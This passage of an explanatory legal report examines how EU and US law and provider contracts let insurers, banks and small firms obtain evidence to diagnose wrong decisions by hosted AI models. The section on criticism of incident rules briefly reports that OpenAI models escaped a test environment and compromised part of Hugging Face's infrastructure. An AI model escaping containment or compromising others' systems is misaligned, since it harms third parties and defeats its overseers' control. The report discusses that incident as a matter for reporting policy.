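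Article 53 covers any company that builds an AI system on a general-purpose model, whether or not the system is high-risk, so the insurer can use it today. The model provider must give the insurer the documentation in Annex XII. This includes the model's architecture and number of parameters, the format and maximum size of inputs, and the type and origin of the training data. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Companies that signed the transparency chapter of the EU code of practice also promise to answer reasonable requests for further information within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances.

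The insurer might learn from this documentation that the training data included scanned documents. It would not learn that graders had marked down answers about untidy scans. Annex XII also does not cover which server handled a claim. A diagnosis needs the history of particular requests, but the documentation only describes the model.

A company that builds on a model can also complain to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Since July 2026, the AI Office has had wider powers to demand information, run evaluations and fine companies, as *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes. But the complaint must allege a breach of the Act, and a model can wrongly reject valid claims without its provider breaching anything.

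### Agreements between system makers and their suppliers

Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act comes closest to a right to diagnostic access. The maker of a high-risk AI system and each supplier must specify in writing the "information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance" that the maker needs to comply with the Act. The amended wording in the European Commission's *Article 25* explicitly includes suppliers of AI models. In April 2026, MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported a provisional deal to extend the duties to model providers and penalise breaches.

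The Act would require an insurer that priced health cover with a hosted model to keep the system accurate and to monitor it after launch, which is hard to do if the model changes without notice. The insurer could therefore argue under this article that the model's provider should give it dated versions, warning of updates and a way to look up failed requests. The article doesn't list any of these, so the two companies would have to agree on them.

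Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, reads the duty to cooperate as one that companies can choose how to meet but can't waive. On this reading, a supplier may decline a request that isn't necessary for a specific obligation under the Act. The more a component affects the system's risks, the more the system's maker should be able to ask about it. That test would favour the insurer, since the model makes or shapes nearly every decision.

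But Schnurr also proposes letting suppliers exclude high-risk uses in their terms. The exclusion would not protect a supplier that had an existing contract for the system and had marketed its product for such uses or knowingly accepted them. Even with this limit, a model provider might avoid the duty with one sentence in its terms, and the insurer would then have to find another model or give up the project.

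Article 25(2) already has an exemption of this kind. When a company turns an existing AI system that isn't high-risk, such as a general chatbot, into a high-risk one, the original maker must disclose known limitations and failure modes and provide "targeted technical access, including for testing and validation". The maker is exempt if it has clearly ruled out high-risk use.

A cloud host complicates the arrangement. If the insurer reaches Claude through Amazon, its contract may be with Amazon alone, and it can't make a written agreement with a company it has no dealings with. Schnurr recommends passing information along the chain of existing contracts, so the insurer would ask Amazon and Amazon would ask Anthropic. This is practical, but Article 25(4) doesn't mention requests between two suppliers, so the insurer would need Amazon to promise that it had obtained matching commitments from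 Anthropic.

Suppliers worry most about trade secrets and a flood of vague requests. Schnurr suggests that a trusted third party could check sensitive information and give the system maker only its conclusion. An independent investigator hired for a deployer's case could do this under an ordinary contract. The alternative is to send the information to a regulator, but the article as written doesn't provide for that.

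### Serious incidents and explanations

Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the maker of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the national authorities within 15 days of when it or the user becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A user that discovers an incident must immediately tell the maker, then the authorities.

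A few hundred wrong rejections would not automatically meet the Act's definition, which covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Rejections that fell mainly on one ethnic group might qualify, but rejections caused by handwriting probably wouldn't, unless people who submit handwritten receipts tend to share a characteristic such as old age.

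The maker must investigate its own incident, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that may affect later evaluation of the causes. The rule makes sense because a hasty repair can destroy evidence. A maker that uses a hosted model can preserve its own software and logs, but it can't stop the model provider from changing the servers. It would need a contract that requires the provider to preserve the rest.

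The European Commission's *Article 86* lets a person harmed by a decision based on a high-risk Annex III system demand an explanation from the organisation that used the system. The explanation has to cover the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken", but it does not have to trace the cause through the model's weights. An insurer that priced a health policy could probably comply by disclosing the facts the system relied on and how staff reviewed its output. If the cause was a bad association in the model, the insurer could sincerely give a clear explanation that was wrong, and Article 86 gives the insurer no right to ask the model provider for a better one.

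### What data protection law adds

The insurer's claims contain personal data, so the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the assistant now, whether or not it is high-risk. Usually, the insurer is the *controller*, which decides why and how to use the data, and the model provider is the *processor*, which handles the data on the insurer's behalf.

Article 28 of the GDPR requires the contract between a controller and a processor to make the processor provide the information the controller needs to check its compliance. The processor must also allow audits, including inspections, by the controller or an auditor the controller chooses. Under Article 33, the processor must report a personal data breach to the controller without undue delay. These rights apply to controllers of any size.

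However, these rights concern how the provider handles data, and a wrong answer is usually not a data breach. The insurer could demand an account of what happened on the servers if the assistant put one customer's medical details in another customer's letter. But if the assistant read the right documents and still rejected a valid claim, the provider could reply that it had handled the data exactly as agreed.

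The GDPR can also require more explanation than the AI Act does. A policyholder who receives a significant decision made solely by automated means can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that this means explaining the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. If a company claims that part of the answer is a trade secret, a court or data protection authority has to see the material and weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the policyholder's interest in an explanation. The insurer therefore can't simply reply that its supplier's model is confidential. It could reduce this problem by having staff really review the claims and make the final decision.

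### Banks and insurers

Financial firms in the EU, including banks and most insurers, have much stronger rights under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025. DORA regulates these firms' contracts with suppliers of digital services, and a model reached over an API almost certainly counts as such a service.

Every such contract must require the supplier to help when an incident affects the service, either free of charge or at a price fixed beforehand. If the service supports a *critical or important function*, DORA requires further clauses:

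- The firm, its appointed auditor and its regulator have unrestricted rights to access, inspect and audit the supplier.
- They can copy relevant documents on site if these are critical to the supplier's operations.
- The supplier must report developments that could materially affect the service.
- The contract includes performance targets and a transition period for leaving.

Claims handling is probably important enough if the assistant decides a large share of an insurer's claims. With these clauses, the insurer could have sent an auditor to examine Anthropic's routing records after the faults of August 2025. But it would first have needed a reason to suspect the routing, and the audit could have taken longer than the repair.

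The wording is also open to dispute. DORA lets the supplier agree on another form of assurance if an inspection would affect other customers' rights. If a model serves many companies on the same machines, the supplier will probably offer a certificate or a joint audit. Either may be enough to check security, but neither is likely to explain one insurer's wrong rejections.

DORA also defines an incident as an event that compromises the security of computer systems and harms data or services. Corrupted output from a misconfigured server might fit that definition. A bad association learned in training probably doesn't, since every machine is working as designed. An insurer would benefit from writing its own definition of an incident into the contract, such as any unexplained doubling of the error rate on a fixed set of reviewed claims.

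In November 2025, European financial supervisors placed 19 technology companies under direct oversight as critical suppliers to the financial sector. The supervisors can question and inspect these companies. The first list of these suppliers included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which host many AI models, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

US banks rely more on guidance. In 2023, the federal banking agencies advised banks to consider audit rights, access to records, notice of problems and control over subcontractors when they negotiate with suppliers. The guidance does not bind suppliers, and the agencies treat guidance as lacking the force of law. A bank that ignores it can still expect questions from its examiners, who may also examine companies that perform certain services for banks.

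The agencies addressed a problem like the insurer's in their 2011 guidance on models, which was the standard text for years. They told banks to ask vendors for evidence of how a model was developed and tested. If a vendor kept the code secret, banks were to rely more on testing the model's behaviour and comparing its predictions with their own outcomes. This is still reasonable advice for a company with only black-box access.

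### Evidence in court

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive will give some injured people access to a company's evidence. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. Software counts as a product, including AI that customers use over a network.

A person seeking compensation must first show that the claim is plausible. A court can then order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence "at its disposal". The order is limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. If the defendant does not disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely.

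These rules make withholding evidence risky, but the insurer couldn't use them itself. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data, with exclusions for professional use. A policyholder who loses money because the assistant rejected a valid claim has suffered none of these. A patient who receives a dangerous dose because of a hospital's AI system has a much better case.

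The patient could sue the company that built the system, and possibly the model provider as the maker of a defective component. The builder would have to hand over its prompts and logs but couldn't disclose server records it didn't have. If the builder paid compensation, it could try to recover money from the model provider under national law. For that claim, it might need evidence that the provider had deleted long before.

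The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI in a wider range of cases, but withdrew it in 2025. The insurer's remaining legal route is an ordinary contract claim, where its access to evidence depends on the national court and the terms of the contract.

### What standard contracts offer

In their standard business terms, the large AI companies promise little that would help with a diagnosis. The 2025 terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft covered how the companies protected customers' data and when they would report a security breach. None of the companies promised to explain a wrong answer, let customers inspect the model or keep the server records for a particular request. By default, all three kept API prompts and answers for no more than about 30 days, with exceptions for suspected abuse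 and legal duties. The period was shorter under zero data retention.

A customer who complains about a wrong answer therefore has only weeks to ask for evidence. Suppose the insurer rejects a claim on 1 March, the customer appeals on 10 April and staff confirm the mistake on 20 April. The provider might have deleted its copy of the evidence three weeks earlier.

The same terms restricted how customers could study a model. OpenAI prohibited attempts to extract its models or discover their underlying components. Anthropic prohibited customers from reverse engineering or duplicating its services. Microsoft prohibited customers from using its AI services to discover the underlying components of models, algorithms or systems.

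It is unclear how much diagnostic work these bans cover. Resending a rejected claim with a typed receipt looks like ordinary use, while calculating a model's hidden dimension from its logits looks like extraction. Searching thousands of one-token prompts for near-ties, to detect changes in the model, could count as either. The insurer could settle this with a clause that permits repeated queries, edited inputs and statistical tests on its own account to detect and explain failures.

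The EU's 2009 Software Directive lets anyone with the right to use a copy of a program observe, study and test the program to understand the ideas behind it, and a contract can't remove this right. This is of limited help to customers of a hosted model, because they never receive a copy.

The EU's model clauses for public buyers of AI are more favourable to the buyer. A group of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission published them in 2023 and revised them in 2025, with one version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for other systems. Public bodies can choose whether to use them.

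The clauses deal with documentation, logging and audits of the supplier's compliance. The 2023 version also required the supplier to help explain individual decisions on request, by naming the main factors and the changes to the input that would have led to a different result. Under that version, the insurer's supplier would have to find out whether a typed receipt would have changed the decision. None of the three companies' standard terms offered anything similar.

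These clauses bind only the company that signs them, often a software firm that rents its model from someone else. The firm could answer the question about receipts by editing the claim and rerunning it many times. But it would need the same promises from the model provider to find out whether the provider had changed a default or misrouted the request.

### The criticism and the industry's case

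Many organisations can't use their rights because they haven't kept their own evidence. Piernot argued in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (November 2026) that the organisation that has to explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. Business software commonly records an AI service's inputs and outputs, but omits the model version, the retrieved documents, the thresholds and other details that affected the result.

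This criticism partly applies to deployers themselves, because the retrieved documents and thresholds are in their own software. The privacy association IAPP also finds that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that these cover the AI systems concerned, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. A better contract with the provider would not solve that. The provider does, however, hold the actual server configuration, and no law clearly entitles the insurer to see it.

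Critics of the incident rules focus on more dramatic failures. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during an internal security evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported this to the EU authorities. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) judges that the incident was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be.

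In September, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the research organisation GovAI, observed that the EU rules don't require an independent outside investigation after a report or make developers routinely share the lessons. California officials considered the incident below their state's threshold for mandatory reporting. The investigations that took place were limited and voluntary, and they left important questions open.

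GovAI recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, rules on what data developers must preserve, and checks that developers make the repairs they promise. Of these, the preservation rules would help deployers most, if they covered ordinary customers' requests.

The industry also says it wants information to be shared. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from a body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and the largest cloud hosts, calls for "timely notification of actionable information to the right sets of actors". But the paper deals with large-scale risks such as biological misuse and loss of control, so those actors probably do not include an insurer with 300 wrong rejections.

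Schnurr makes the more direct case for suppliers. If the duty to share information is uncertain or excessive, suppliers may refuse to supply high-risk uses, and patients could lose a useful medical system. A supplier with many customers could also receive so many speculative requests that it takes longer to answer the good ones. The paper belongs to a series that had support or input from Microsoft, which hosts other companies' models, although Schnurr is responsible for the paper's conclusions.

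Suppliers may withdraw, since the law already lets some of them exclude high-risk uses. But that risk is a weak argument against small, standard disclosures. A provider that let customers look up the model version, server group and settings for a request would have few written enquiries to answer, and could charge a modest fee for harder questions.

### What a bank can negotiate and a small firm can't

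A large bank has two advantages over a small firm when negotiating with a provider. DORA requires certain contract clauses, so the bank's lawyers can tell the provider that the bank may not sign without them. The bank also spends enough for the provider to take its requests seriously. If a diagnostic request takes two days of an engineer's time at $1,000 a day, it costs the provider $2,000. That is 0.04% of the yearly revenue from a bank that spends $5 million, and 40% of the yearly revenue from an insurance broker that spends $5,000.

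The broker may not be able to rely on DORA either, since the regulation exempts small and medium-sized insurance brokers and the smallest insurers. The broker either accepts the standard terms online or looks for another supplier. Its rights come from laws that don't depend on its size, mainly data protection law and, if it builds its own product, the documentation under Article 53. The EU's Data Act also gives companies some protection when another company imposes unfair terms about data. For example, a term generally can't stop a customer from obtaining a copy of the data it supplied or generated. This protection would cover the broker's prompts more clearly than the provider's routing records.

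A small firm can still benefit from someone else's bargaining power. The large cloud companies offer special contract terms to financial customers, so a small regulated firm may do better buying a model through one of them. It would need to check whether those terms also cover the model provider or only the cloud company's machines. A trade association could negotiate one set of terms and one joint audit for several hundred members.

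Some useful terms cost the provider so little that even a small customer could reasonably ask for them:

| Term to ask for | What it would help the customer do |
|---|---|
| Dated model versions, with 60 days' notice before one changes or expires | Compare the old and new versions on the same claims |
| Operating records for each request, kept for 12 months without the customer's text | Find out whether failures share a server or setting |
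| A freeze on deletion within two working days of a complaint | Preserve evidence while staff review the claims |
| Permission to run diagnostic tests | Search for causes without breaching the contract |
| The same commitments from every company behind the service | Get an answer when the model comes through a host |

If the provider refuses all of these, the firm can still prepare a standard complaint in which it lists the request identifiers and asks the provider to preserve its records. It should send the complaint on the day it notices the first unexplained failure, because the evidence may be gone before the parties agree on who is responsible.
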